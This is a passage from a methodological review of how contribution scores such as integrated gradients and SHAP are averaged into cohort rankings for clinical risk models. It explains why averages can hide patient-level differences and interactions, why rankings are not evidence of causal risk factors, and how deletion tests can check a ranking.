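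A researcher interested in the cases can still show them separately, next to the same calculation for patients who stayed well. For a rare cancer, the researcher should not simply pool the two groups at equal size if the result is meant to describe the population.

### What a confidence interval measures

Rao and colleagues publish a 95% confidence interval with each average. The interval shows how precisely they estimated the mean, so a narrow one does not by itself show that a code has a consistent effect across patients. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains the difference between precision and spread with an example of blood sugar in 36 people. The mean is 106 mg/dL and the standard deviation is 30, so about 95% of individuals should fall between 46 and 166. The standard error of the mean is 30/√36 = 5, so the 95% confidence interval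 runs from 96 to 116, and most of the 36 people may lie outside it.

The 100 diabetes carriers in the first table have an average score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is 0.03 and the confidence interval is 0.54 to 0.66, which contains no patient's score. With 10,000 carriers in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 0.594 and 0.606, but the patients' scores would vary as much as before. For the drug whose scores cancel, 10,000 carriers would give an interval of −0.02 to 0.02, which looks like proof that the drug has no effect.

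A reader who knows the number of carriers, n, can recover the standard deviation by multiplying half the width of the interval by √n/2. For 1,000 carriers, an interval of ±0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16. But the standard deviation wouldn't reveal separate groups of patients. The range within two standard deviations of the diabetes average is 0 to 1.2, which leaves out all ten patients who score 1.5.

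The interval also does not reflect how the average would change after retraining the network or choosing a different reference input.

### Showing every patient

The simplest remedy is to show the distribution of scores. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) does this with SHAP values for a decision-tree-based model of the risk of death over 20 years, trained on 14,407 people with 79 features. Each feature has a row in which every person is a dot, positioned by their score and coloured by their value for that feature. Dots pile up where many people have similar scores. A feature that matters a little for everyone and one that matters greatly for a few can look the same in a bar chart of averages, but in this plot the second has a long tail.

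Many of the medical tests had such tails, so features with a low average were very important for some individuals. The rare large effects always raised the risk. *Explainable AI for Trees* takes this to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early but few to live unusually long.

A second plot places each person's blood pressure on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical axis. People with a systolic pressure of 180 mmHg had very different scores because high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more in younger people. Without interactions, everyone with the same blood pressure would have nearly the same score, so vertical spread is a sign that blood pressure interacts with other features.

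A diagnosis code is only present or absent, so a clinical version could plot the scores of patients who have the code and colour the dots by age or time since it was recorded. Diabetes would show two clusters, at 0.5 and 1.5. If there is only room for a table, percentiles are a reasonable substitute, provided they reach far enough into the tails. For diabetes, both quartiles are 0.5 and would miss the second cluster, but the 95th percentile is 1.5. *Effector* (2024), a software package for models of tabular data, reports a heterogeneity score for each feature, which measures how much individual effects vary around the feature's average curve.

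### Splitting the cohort

A distribution shows that patients differ, but not why. Stratifying means calculating a separate average for each group, and it works well when the researcher chooses the right groups. Dividing the diabetes carriers by weight loss gives averages of 0.5 and 1.5, and every patient's score equals their group's average.

Comparing averages between the wrong subgroups can be falsely reassuring. If condition k is equally common in men and women, the drug whose scores cancel averages 0 in both sexes. Rao and colleagues found similar average patterns in men and women, but patients of the same sex could still differ widely.

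Herbinger and colleagues' algorithm, GADGET, chooses the groups by searching for the split of the data that makes the effects within each group as similar as possible. It then repeats the search inside each group, as in a decision tree. GADGET works on effect curves and SHAP values, but one can apply the same idea to integrated gradients. For the 100 diabetes carriers, the squared differences from the average add up to 9. Splitting the carriers by weight loss reduces this total to 0, while splitting them by sex leaves it at 9 if weight loss is equally common in men and women. The algorithm would therefore choose weight loss.

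Among thousands of codes, some will separate the scores by chance, so researchers should check any division on patients they did not use to find it. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of features can also produce too many plots to understand, and propose a filtering step for such cases.

*GRANITE* (2026) uses a similar division to find groups in which different explanation methods agree, since interactions and correlated features make them disagree. *Regional Explanations* (2026) replaces the individual scores with regional ones. It groups similar inputs into regions and measures how much the model's error grows in each region when a feature is removed. The method assumes that the model is roughly additive inside each region, and the paper describes choosing the regions as a key challenge.

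Replacing the scores has an advantage over stratification, which corrects the averaging but not the scores themselves. Among patients with both diabetes and weight loss, the average diabetes score of 1.5 matches each patient's score, but removing the diabetes code would still lower the logit by 2.5.

### Clustering patients by their scores

Researchers who don't know which groups to look for can cluster the scores. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) proposed Global Attribution Mapping, which replaces the single average with several typical explanations and the number of cases each one covers.

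The method first converts each case's scores into shares, by taking absolute values and dividing by their total. Next it measures how differently each pair of cases ranks the features. One of its two distance measures is

distance = Σ w_i w_j, over pairs of features i and j that the two cases rank in opposite orders

where w_i is the product of feature i's shares in the two cases. Finally, it groups the cases around K medoids. A medoid is the real case with the smallest total distance to the other members of its group, so each typical explanation belongs to an actual case instead of being an average that may fit nobody. Researchers can choose K with the silhouette score, which compares similarity within groups to similarity between them.

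Ibrahim and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data with two features. Feature A alone predicted the class in half of the data, and feature B alone in the rest. They trained a small network to 99% accuracy and used LIME to compute scores for 2,000 test cases. Their method found two groups, one of 953 cases with 93% of the importance on A and one of 1,047 with 95% on B. When they made A the predictive feature in 75% of cases, the groups contained 72% and 28% of the test cases. A single average over all cases would have shown two moderately important features in both experiments.

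Integrated gradients gave a less accurate result. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for a reference input that gave a neutral prediction, and obtained groups of 610 cases that relied on A and 1,390 that relied on B, although A was the predictive feature in at least half of the data. They report that group sizes varied greatly with the reference input. Clustering therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the reference, and the choice of reference could change how many patients in a cohort appear to belong to each group.

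The method revealed less on real data. For a network that used 23 features to classify mushrooms as poisonous or not, integrated gradients gave three groups, which shared on average seven of their ten most important features. For a network that identified three species of iris, LIME scores formed three clear groups, but these matched the network's species predictions almost exactly, and the researchers already had those predictions.

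They also ran two small user studies with data on home loans. In the first, 55 online workers saw an explanation with the feature names removed and had to discard the three least important of ten features. In 94% of cases they chose the three that the researchers had filled with random numbers. In the second, 55 credit specialists compared the method with SP-LIME, which selects a varied set of individual explanations. Almost equal numbers preferred the method, preferred SP-LIME, or had no preference.

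The method would need changes before it could work on patient histories. Taking absolute values discards the direction of each contribution, so a patient with scores of +0.8 and +0.2 for two codes and another with −0.8 and +0.2 get the same shares and can end up in the same group. Missing codes cause a worse problem, because Ibrahim and colleagues designed the measure for data in which every feature appears in every case. A code missing from a patient's record has a share of zero, so it has zero weight in the distance. Two patients with no codes in common are then at a distance of zero, as if their explanations were identical.

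The formula can also give odd results when all the features are present. If two features have shares of 0.93 and 0.07 in one case and 0.05 and 0.95 in another, the distance between the cases is 0.003. If the shares are 0.55 and 0.45 in one case and 0.45 and 0.55 in the other, the distance is 0.061, about 20 times as large, although the two explanations are nearly the same.

A clinical version could keep the signs, use logit scores and an ordinary measure of distance, and cluster only the carriers of one code by their scores for that code. Clustering whole records would mostly sort patients by their diseases. For diabetes, clustering only the carriers would separate the 90 patients who score 0.5 from the ten who score 1.5, and comparing their records would then show that the ten had all lost weight. Herbinger and colleagues prefer decision trees to this kind of clustering, which they say can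 lead to misleading interpretations. A tree also defines each group by a rule, such as the presence of weight loss, that others can apply to new patients.

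## Is the average a faithful account of how the model reasons?

If diabetes comes first in a cohort ranking, a reader could draw three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence. The model's output may depend on diabetes codes on average, the model may use these codes in the same way in most patients, or the ranking may describe the steps by which the model estimates risk.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
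|---|---|
| The output depends on the code on average | Removing the code from carriers' records changes the output more, on average, than removing other codes |
| The model uses the code in the same way in most patients | The changes have the same sign and a similar size in most carriers |
| The ranking describes the steps of the calculation | Experiments on quantities inside the network show what it computes from the codes and how the output depends on it |

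In the cohort of 200 invented patients, deleting the diabetes code lowers the logit by 0.5 in 90 carriers and by 2.5 in the other ten, who have also lost weight. The average drop across the 100 carriers is 0.7, so the output depends on diabetes. But the model does not use the code uniformly, and these numbers don't show how it calculates the joint effect of diabetes and weight loss.

Researchers tend to average contribution scores and then describe the result as an account of the steps in the model's reasoning. Rao and colleagues do this when they present TRisk's ranking as insight into its decision-making.

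### Average dependence and uniform use

Scores can pass a test on average and still fail in many individual cases. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) deleted inputs from 30 sales series in order of importance and compared the results with deletion in random order. The scores clearly beat random order on average, but the standard deviation of their advantage was about as large as its mean. If the advantage were normally distributed and the two were equal, the scores would do worse than random order in about one series in six. The paper claims faithfulness only for the population of series, and this evidence supports no broader claim.

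The closest test on patient data is in *Chain-of-Influence* (2025), which describes a clinical model that produces its own importance scores. The paper adds up each feature's scores over time and then masks the one, three or five features ranked at the top, middle or bottom. In kidney disease data and MIMIC-IV, masking the top features changed the predictions 2 to 2.5 times as much as masking the middle ones, and 4 to 5 times as much as masking the bottom ones. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on the top features on average. However, the scores are not integrated gradients, and the experiment does not compare an averaged ranking with each patient's own scores. No published study seems to make this comparison for patient histories.

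A combining rule can also hide the codes that a model uses inconsistently. *BiPETE* ranks codes by the ratio

RC = average score in correctly predicted cases / average score in correctly predicted controls

and leaves out every code whose two averages have opposite signs. Those are the codes whose effect most clearly depends on the patient. Its developers acknowledge that attention can give the same code different scores in different patients or visits, but readers of the ranking cannot see how often this happened.

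The ratio can also give the wrong direction for a contribution. *BiPETE* interprets values above 1 as contributions towards a substance use disorder and values below 1 as contributions against it. But a code that averages +0.1 in cases and +0.2 in controls has a ratio of 0.5, so it counts as protective although it raised the output in both groups. A code that averages −0.4 in cases and −0.2 in controls has a ratio of 2, so it counts as a risk although it lowered the output in both. The ratio can also become very large when the average in controls is close to zero, which probably explains the value of 270 for nerve disorders of the lower limb in the smaller cohort.

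### One sentence's scores against the average

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares averaged scores with scores for single examples. It applies SHAP to internal features of a language model, so its results may not carry over to integrated gradients on patient histories.

The language model was GPT-2 Small. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal vectors from a dictionary of 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network with 32 hidden units, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then computed SHAP values for each classifier's output.

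To test the scores, they set one feature at a time to zero inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of the word "wonderful" relative to "awful". For each of 100 sentences, they compared the measured effects with the sentence's own SHAP values and with the average SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, using the top 20 features from each of the two rankings. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. "Importance" ignores signs and "direction" includes them.

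| | Logistic regression: own scores | Logistic regression: averaged scores | Neural network: own scores | Neural network: averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance, all features | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Importance, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction, all features | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

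Among features active in a sentence, the sentence's own scores ranked importance no better than the averaged scores for the logistic regression, and worse for the neural network. They looked much better when inactive features were included, because they reflected which features were active. Many features with high average scores are inactive in any one sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A comparison on patient histories would also need to be limited to codes the patient has, since deleting an absent code changes nothing.

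The sentence's own scores were still better than the averaged scores at showing whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys this information about particular cases. This fits the earlier example of a drug whose positive and negative scores cancel.

However, their choice of reference may explain much of this result. For the logistic regression, they show that a feature's averaged score is

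averaged score = weight × average of (activity − reference activity)

where the reference activity is the mean over 100 other sentences. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the average difference should be close to zero. Its sign then depends mostly on which sentences happened to be in each sample. The same should be roughly true for the neural network. The size of the difference still tends to be larger for features with large weights and variable activity, which could be why the averages remained useful for importance. Averages also share one set of chance signs across all 100 sentences, so the very small p-values for direction do not rule out this explanation.

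Cohort scores computed from an empty reference history do not have this problem, because their averages don't have to be near zero. The problem is likely when expected gradients use reference patients from the same cohort. The experiment's scores and test also concern different models, since the scores explain the two classifiers and the test measures changes in GPT-2. Even the scores for individual sentences agreed only weakly with the measured directions.

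### The population being tested

The result of a faithfulness test also depends on which patients are in it. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines one measure, consistency, as the probability that two cases with the same explanation also get the same prediction. This probability depends on how common different kinds of cases are, so it can change even when the model and the explanation method stay the same.

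They showed this with a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They divided the test cases into two populations with different proportions of high and low earners, and measured the consistency of four explanation methods in each. The consistency of all four methods differed between the populations. Anchors, which explains a prediction with a simple rule, was the most consistent method in one population, at 0.934, while SHAP was the most consistent in the other, at 0.885.

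Dasgupta and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, and consistency as they define it would reveal little about the method. They prove that exact SHAP values are perfectly consistent because the values add up to the output minus a constant. The same holds for integrated gradients with a fixed reference output, by completeness. But their estimate of consistency assigns zero to any explanation that occurs only once, and exact SHAP values rarely repeat. The unrounded values therefore scored 0.02 on the census data, while rounding them made explanations repeat and raised the estimate to 0.95. SHAP's scores in the two populations also come from rounded values, so they do not measure the consistency of the exact ones.

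The dependence on the population is clearer with deletion. In the diabetes model, the contribution score equals the effect of deleting diabetes from the history of a patient who has not lost weight, but is 1 lower than that effect for a patient who has. The average squared error is therefore 0.1 if a tenth of the patients with diabetes have lost weight, and 0.5 if half have.

Clinical data show a similar change for integrated gradients. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, trained a network on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital and applied it to later admissions from MIMIC-IV. The network ranked patients almost equally well in both datasets, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.861 and 0.864. But when they replaced the measurements that integrated gradients scored highest, the change in the prediction, averaged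 over several numbers of replacements, fell from 0.086 to 0.045. The integrated gradients scores had therefore become much less useful for finding the measurements that affected the predictions. Both datasets come from the same hospital, so a move to another country could make a larger difference.

A hospital that adopts a model should therefore repeat the faithfulness tests on its own patients. Good predictive accuracy on those patients does not show that the published cohort ranking still applies.

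### The best case for averages

Three arguments support the use of averages: errors cancel, rankings agree across cohorts, and known risk factors appear near the top.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's results provide some support for the argument about errors. Among active features in the neural network, the averaged scores correlated at 0.37 with measured importance, compared with 0.08 for the sentence's own scores. This suggests that averaging preserves information about which features matter consistently. An average over many patients may likewise identify an important code more reliably than one patient's noisy scores.

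Averaging does not remove errors that all the scores share, such as those from an unsuitable reference input. *BiPETE* argues that the axioms of integrated gradients let researchers combine individual scores naturally into findings about a dataset. Completeness carries over to averages over the whole cohort, but no axiom guarantees that a code's average describes how the model uses that code in most patients.

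Similar rankings across cohorts are weaker evidence of faithfulness if the networks are related, as those behind the TRisk rankings in England and Boston may have been. A biased method can also produce similar rankings in different cohorts. For example, taking the highest score for a repeated code would favour chronic diseases in both countries.

Separately trained networks would provide better evidence, but researchers would still be using the same attribution method and combining rule. The two health systems also record many of the same diseases in similar ways. A list of codes ordered by the death rate of patients who have them, made without any network, would probably have cardiac arrest and secondary lung cancer near the top in both countries. To show that a ranking describes the network, researchers need to show that it predicts the network's behaviour better than such a list.

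Agreement between attribution methods has the same weakness. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's neural network, the importance rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. When the researchers slightly increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2, the methods' correlations with the measured importance were only 0.20 to 0.28. No method's correlation with the direction of the effects was statistically significant.

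A ranking that includes known risk factors is plausible, but Yeo and colleagues' results show that a more plausible explanation of a clinical network can be less faithful. They measured plausibility by checking whether each method gave high scores to measurements that indicated severe organ failure on a standard clinical scale. WinIT, which removes measurements within a time window, had the highest area under the ROC curve for two of their five networks, at 0.611 and 0.621, compared with 0.549 and 0.577 for integrated gradients. But when they tested faithfulness by replacing each method's top measurements, the predictions changed by only 0.030 and 0.032 for WinIT, compared with 0.051 and 0.067 for integrated gradients. A clinician who chose WinIT for these two networks because its explanations were more plausible would have chosen a method that was less faithful than integrated gradients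 on this test.

### Between the codes and the risk

Even perfect agreement between contribution scores and deletion tests would not show how a network calculates its output. Consider two networks that both compute

logit = −4 + 2w(d + h)

where w is weight loss, d diabetes and h heart failure. One network first adds diabetes and heart failure to form a measure of chronic disease, then multiplies it by weight loss. The other calculates separate products for diabetes with weight loss and for heart failure with weight loss, then adds them.

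The two networks give the same output for every input, including the fractional values on the path from the reference, so by implementation invariance their scores are also the same. A patient with all three codes gets scores of 1 for diabetes, 1 for heart failure and 2 for weight loss in both networks. Averaging the scores, even over a million patients, therefore can't reveal which network has a combined measure of chronic disease.

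Researchers can distinguish the two networks by changing an intermediate quantity in each and observing the output. Setting the measure of chronic disease to zero in the first network removes the effects of both diagnoses, while setting one product to zero in the second removes the effect of only one. Researchers need this kind of experiment to support a claim about the steps of a calculation.

Yeo and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to make such experiments possible in clinical networks. Their data were 48-hour intensive-care records with about 130 variables, from 28,626 stays in MIMIC-III and 46,140 in MIMIC-IV. They trained five kinds of network to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay longer than seven days. They then froze each network and trained an autoencoder to rebuild its internal vectors from a dictionary of 1,280 concepts.

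Each concept combines a few variables with up to four periods during the stay. In one example, urea and creatinine rise while urine output falls, a pattern doctors would recognise as kidney failure. A separate selector learns which concepts, at which times, are enough to reproduce each patient's prediction. All patients share the same dictionary of concepts, so a researcher can follow one concept across a cohort without first averaging scores for separate measurements.

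Yeo and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring measurements with either the patient's nearest other value of the same variable or the median in the training data. The table shows how far predictions changed. Higher values are better.

| Network | Autoencoder, nearest value | Integrated gradients, nearest value | Autoencoder, median | Integrated gradients, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
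| The same, with pretraining | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.071 | 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.069 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.106 |

The autoencoder did better for four of the five networks when the replacement was the nearest value. When it was the median, integrated gradients did better for four and was almost level on the fifth, HyMaTE. Yeo and colleagues also used the median as the reference for the integrated gradients scores, because it gave better results than zeros, so the second test and the scores share the same reference. They prefer the nearest value because it produces more realistic records. The results do not establish that the autoencoder is generally more reliable at finding important measurements.

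Its main advantage is that researchers can remove a concept from the network's internal representation. For 500 patients, Yeo and colleagues rebuilt the representation without the chosen concepts and passed it to the part of the network that makes the prediction. Removing the 26 concepts that the selector ranked highest changed the predicted probability by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for removing 26 of the selected concepts in random order. This is direct evidence that the prediction depends on what these concepts represent, which no average of input scores can provide. However, it does not show how earlier layers built the representation from the measurements.

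The concepts also depend partly on how the researchers trained the autoencoder. One term in its training objective rewards concepts whose variables belong to the same organ system. Without the parts of the method that organise concepts by organ system and time, the share of concepts coherent in this sense fell from 91.9% to 36.9%, while faithfulness hardly changed. The clinical grouping therefore does not show that the network itself organises patients by organ system. Four clinicians gave a sample of 30 concept labels average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, but a language model had written the labels, and the ratings measure only how plausible they are.

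Retraining with a different random seed gave similar concepts. About 77% of matched pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% by chance. The importance rankings were less stable, with an agreement of 0.40, where 1 is perfect and chance gave 0.07. The clinical network was the same each time, so these differences came from the autoencoder and selector.

When Yeo and colleagues compared different clinical networks, at least 77% of matched concepts again shared most of their main variables. But agreement on which concepts mattered for predictions fell to between 0.09 and 0.16, close to the 0.06 expected by chance. The networks had apparently learned similar groups of variables from the same data but relied on them differently. Some of the disagreement must come from the autoencoder, but the result is still a reason not to assume that networks with similar lists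 of clinical features make similar calculations.

Yeo and colleagues designed the method for intensive-care measurements, which fit into a grid of variables and hours. A history with thousands of possible codes over several decades would need a different design. Nobody seems to have used such a method to test what TRisk or the pancreatic cancer models compute between the input codes and the predicted risk.

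### A test for a cohort ranking

Researchers can test the other two claims, average dependence and uniform use, with the model and records they already have. For each carrier of a code, they would remove every entry of it and run the model again. If F is the logit, the effect in patient n is

D_n = F(x_n) − F(x_n without the code)

They would then compare D_n with the code's average score and with the patient's own score, summed over all entries of the code. The table shows this comparison for the diabetes model and for the earlier drug that raises the logit in half of its users and lowers it in the rest. The errors are average squared differences from D_n.

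| Code | Average score in carriers | Average effect of deletion | Error of the average score | Error of patients' own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Weight loss | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drug with opposite effects | 0.0 | −1.0 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The comparison separates errors caused by averaging from errors already present in the individual scores. For diabetes, most of the error comes from averaging. No single number could do much better, since even the true average effect of 0.7 has an error of 0.36. For weight loss, averaging adds no error because all ten carriers have the same score, but that score covers only half of the interaction with diabetes. The drug's average has both kinds of error.

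To test average dependence, researchers should compare the ranking of codes by average score with their ranking by the average effect of deleting them. The test should include codes from the middle and bottom of the list, since testing only the top ten would miss important codes with low scores. Ranking codes by the death rate among patients who have them would be a useful control. If that ranking predicts the effects of deletion as well as the contribution scores do, the scores have added little information about the network.

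To test whether the model uses each code uniformly, they should publish the distribution of D_n for each code. One simple summary is the share of carriers whose effect has the most common sign, a measure that Xie and Al-Moubayed apply to SHAP values. This share would be 50% for the drug and 100% for diabetes. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, which for diabetes is five times as large in some carriers as in others, so they should also report percentiles. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, gives formulas for both the average signed score and the average absolute score of each word. Reporting both averages of D_n would show whether a small signed average comes from large effects in opposite directions cancelling out.

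The result may depend on how researchers remove the code, so they should repeat the test with at least two methods, such as deleting the entry and replacing it with a code from a similar patient. Removing a random code with the same number of entries from the same record would show how much of the effect comes from shortening the history. When codes duplicate each other, such as type 2 diabetes and metformin, researchers should also test removing both.

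Adding the code to similar patients who don't have it would be a useful companion test. Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two changes, deleting the only emotional word or adding a short emotional clause. They checked whether they could use SHAP scores to identify the internal features whose activity had changed. The area under the ROC curve was 0.520 for deletions, barely above chance, and 0.792 for additions. With patient histories, researchers would also have to choose a date for the added code and check that the new record is medically possible.

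The computation required is modest. Scoring Rao and colleagues' 99,382 test patients with 50 integration steps would take about 5 million gradient calculations. Deleting 100 codes, each recorded in 5,000 patients, would take 500,000 ordinary runs of the model.

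## Can a high cohort score reveal a risk factor for the disease?

A cohort ranking that passed every deletion test would accurately describe one network, which learned to predict outcomes from whatever doctors, laboratories and billing clerks had entered. An entry can predict a disease very well without helping to cause it. Medical researchers use "risk factor" for both predictors and causes, so it is easy to confuse the two.

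Some predictive codes represent early symptoms of the disease. Jaundice ranks high shortly before a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer because the tumour can block the bile duct. Treating the jaundice would not prevent the cancer. Other codes represent treatments. People who take statins may have more heart attacks than people who don't, even though the drugs prevent heart attacks, because doctors prescribe them to patients at high risk. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

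A code's score can also reflect how clinics record diagnoses. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) cites evidence that financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased new diagnoses. A depression code may therefore partly identify clinics that screen thoroughly, and those clinics probably detect more of other diseases too.

A code can also stand in for an unrecorded factor, as Nigo and colleagues warn about their MRSA scores. *Difference Between Users and Nonusers of a Patient Portal*, a study from the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, points out that people who use an online portal may be more motivated to look after their health. A network could learn to predict a lower risk for portal users, but signing up an unmotivated patient might not reduce that patient's risk.

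### Asthma and anaemia in BERT-LER

BERT-LER, Du and colleagues' model, shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. They first trained the network to predict hidden codes, using roughly half of a database of about 75 million patients. They then trained it further for particular tasks. One was to predict which patients with controlled asthma would lose control within a year, using 19,575 training patients.

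To rank the codes, they averaged each code's integrated gradients scores over the test patients and reduced the averages of rare codes:

adjusted score = average score × max(0, 1 − k/n)

Here n is the number of times the code occurs and k is a minimum the researchers choose. With k = 30, a code that occurs 40 times keeps a quarter of its average score, and one that occurs 3,000 times keeps 99%. This stops rare codes from leading the list by luck, but it penalises a rare code equally whether its scores are consistent or erratic.

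The reference was a zero vector only for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. For demographic entries such as race, it was the average embedding of the category, and for laboratory results it was the middle of the range. The positive score for Black patients is therefore relative to an average of all the race entries, including "unknown", not to white patients.

The familiar risk factors at the top of the asthma ranking (severity codes, obesity, and drugs such as albuterol and montelukast) also ranked high in two other kinds of model trained on the same records. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, given how the outcome was defined. Patients counted as having lost control if they filled six or more prescriptions for rescue inhalers in the follow-up year, or had two outpatient visits with an asthma code. Of the 1,636 test patients who lost control, 1,397 were counted under this kind of criterion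 and only 239 had an exacerbation. Someone with five prescriptions in the first year and six in the second would qualify. Albuterol may therefore rank high partly because people who fill many prescriptions keep filling them.

Other matches with the literature are less convincing, and it is easy to find a medical explanation for almost any score. Du and colleagues excluded anyone with evidence of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease before the index date, but a code for that disease still ranks high, and they do not explain why. They support the negative score for ages 10 to 19 with research on adolescents, but they excluded everyone under 18, so only 18- and 19-year-olds from that group could have been in the study. Higher blood urea nitrogen and a higher filtration rate both lowered the predicted risk. Du and colleagues suggest that healthy kidneys go with better general health, but high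 urea nitrogen usually indicates worse kidney function, so their explanation fits only the filtration rate.

For a second task, Du and colleagues used public records of 6,739 Stanford patients to predict whether a blood test would show anaemia. The drug hydroxyurea contributed strongly to predictions of anaemia. They found little support for this in the literature and cite a report of a single patient. The finding could still reflect a real side effect, since hydroxyurea can suppress the bone marrow. But doctors also prescribe it for sickle-cell disease, which itself causes anaemia, and in those patients the drug tends to raise haemoglobin. Either explanation could account for the high score.

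The asthma ranking also lists albuterol several times, because prescribers and pharmacies use different codes for the same inhaler. Du and colleagues advise reading these entries together, since credit can be split arbitrarily among duplicate codes. Their correction for rare codes also lowers scores more when a drug's entries are split across several codes. If an inhaler has three codes that occur 40 times each, each keeps a quarter of its average score when k = 30, whereas a single code for all 120 entries would keep three quarters. Researchers can avoid this by grouping drugs by active ingredient before calculating the ranking.

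### Ordering a test is already informative

Doctors order tests when they suspect something, so a test in the record is informative whatever its result. Agniel and colleagues measured this in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, using 272 kinds of laboratory test to predict who would be alive three years later. After adjustment for age, sex and race, simply having the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients who had one of 211 of these tests were more likely to die than those who had not had it. For the other 22, which include tests typical of routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive.

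Agniel and colleagues found that for 118 of 174 tests, the time of day, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test predicted survival better than the results did. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Of those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high count survived. Doctors rarely test patients in the middle of the night unless the patients are very ill. Whether the patient was in hospital explained only part of the association between the hour and survival.

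Each of their models used one kind of test and a few demographic facts. A network that reads the whole history may already have other evidence that the patient is in hospital, so the timing of a single test may add less. BERT-LER also receives dates without times of day, so it cannot distinguish a test at 4 am from one at 4 pm, but it can detect that a doctor repeated a test the next day.

Du and colleagues warn of this problem in their own laboratory scores. They trained a version of BERT-LER that receives the test codes without the results, then compared this version and the original with a model that receives only diagnoses and demographic details.

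| Input | Area under the ROC curve, loss of asthma control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All codes, with test results | 0.682 | 0.665–0.698 |
| All codes, without test results | 0.676 | 0.660–0.692 |
| Diagnoses and demographic details only | 0.622 | 0.604–0.640 |

The first two rows differ only in the results, so comparing them shows how much the results add to accuracy. For loss of control, they raised the area by 0.006, which could easily be chance. The gain was larger for exacerbations, from 0.706 to 0.724, and much larger for anaemia, from 0.787 to 0.910. BERT-LER can therefore make good use of results, but they helped it little in predicting loss of control.

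The larger gap between 0.622 and 0.676 may not come from test orders alone, because the diagnosis-only model also lacks drugs, procedures and vaccines. For asthma, inhalers alone could account for much of the difference. Removing only the test codes would give a cleaner comparison, but it would not show why the orders help, since an order can reflect the care setting, the doctor's suspicion or an illness that the patient really has.

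The ablation also covers the whole set of tests, so it cannot show whether a particular test's score comes from the test's presence or its result. BERT-LER adds one vector for the test and another for the result, so researchers could report how much each contributes to the score without calculating more gradients. Du and colleagues leave this analysis to future work. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* also reports control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to its model's predictions. Researchers who want to interpret laboratory scores medically should routinely run such controls.

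### True to the model or true to the data

A ranking can also omit a risk factor because the network relies on other inputs that carry the same information. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that researchers have to choose whether to explain the model or the data. They compare two kinds of Shapley value. Interventional values measure how the output changes when one sets an input without changing the others. Observational values measure how the expected output changes when one learns an input's value, which also provides information about the inputs correlated with it.

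Suppose a network's logit is −4 + 2m, where m is 1 if the patient has metformin and 0 otherwise. Half the patients have both metformin and a diabetes code, and half have neither. For a patient with both, the interventional Shapley values are 1 for metformin and 0 for diabetes. The observational values are 0.5 each, because knowing either code reveals the other. Integrated gradients with an empty reference gives 2 and 0, which is true to the model, since an input that the network ignores always scores zero. The ranking would show metformin at the top and no sign of diabetes.

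Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference on survey data from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but observational values still attributed part of the prediction to it because it is correlated with the inputs. This attribution would be wrong in an audit of the model, although it could help an auditor notice a sensitive characteristic that the model uses indirectly.

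They then tested each kind of value on a task that should suit it. For loan applicants, they replaced the highest-scoring features with average values and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. Interventional values worked much better, because changing a feature that the model ignores has no effect. To test discovery, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a linear model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group, then ranked the genes by average absolute score. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes.

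Chen and colleagues achieved much the same with a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Interventional values for this model also recovered more of the true genes, and fitting the model took seconds instead of six hours. For clinical networks, averaging scores over many retrained models, as Caraker and colleagues propose, might similarly split the credit between metformin and diabetes.

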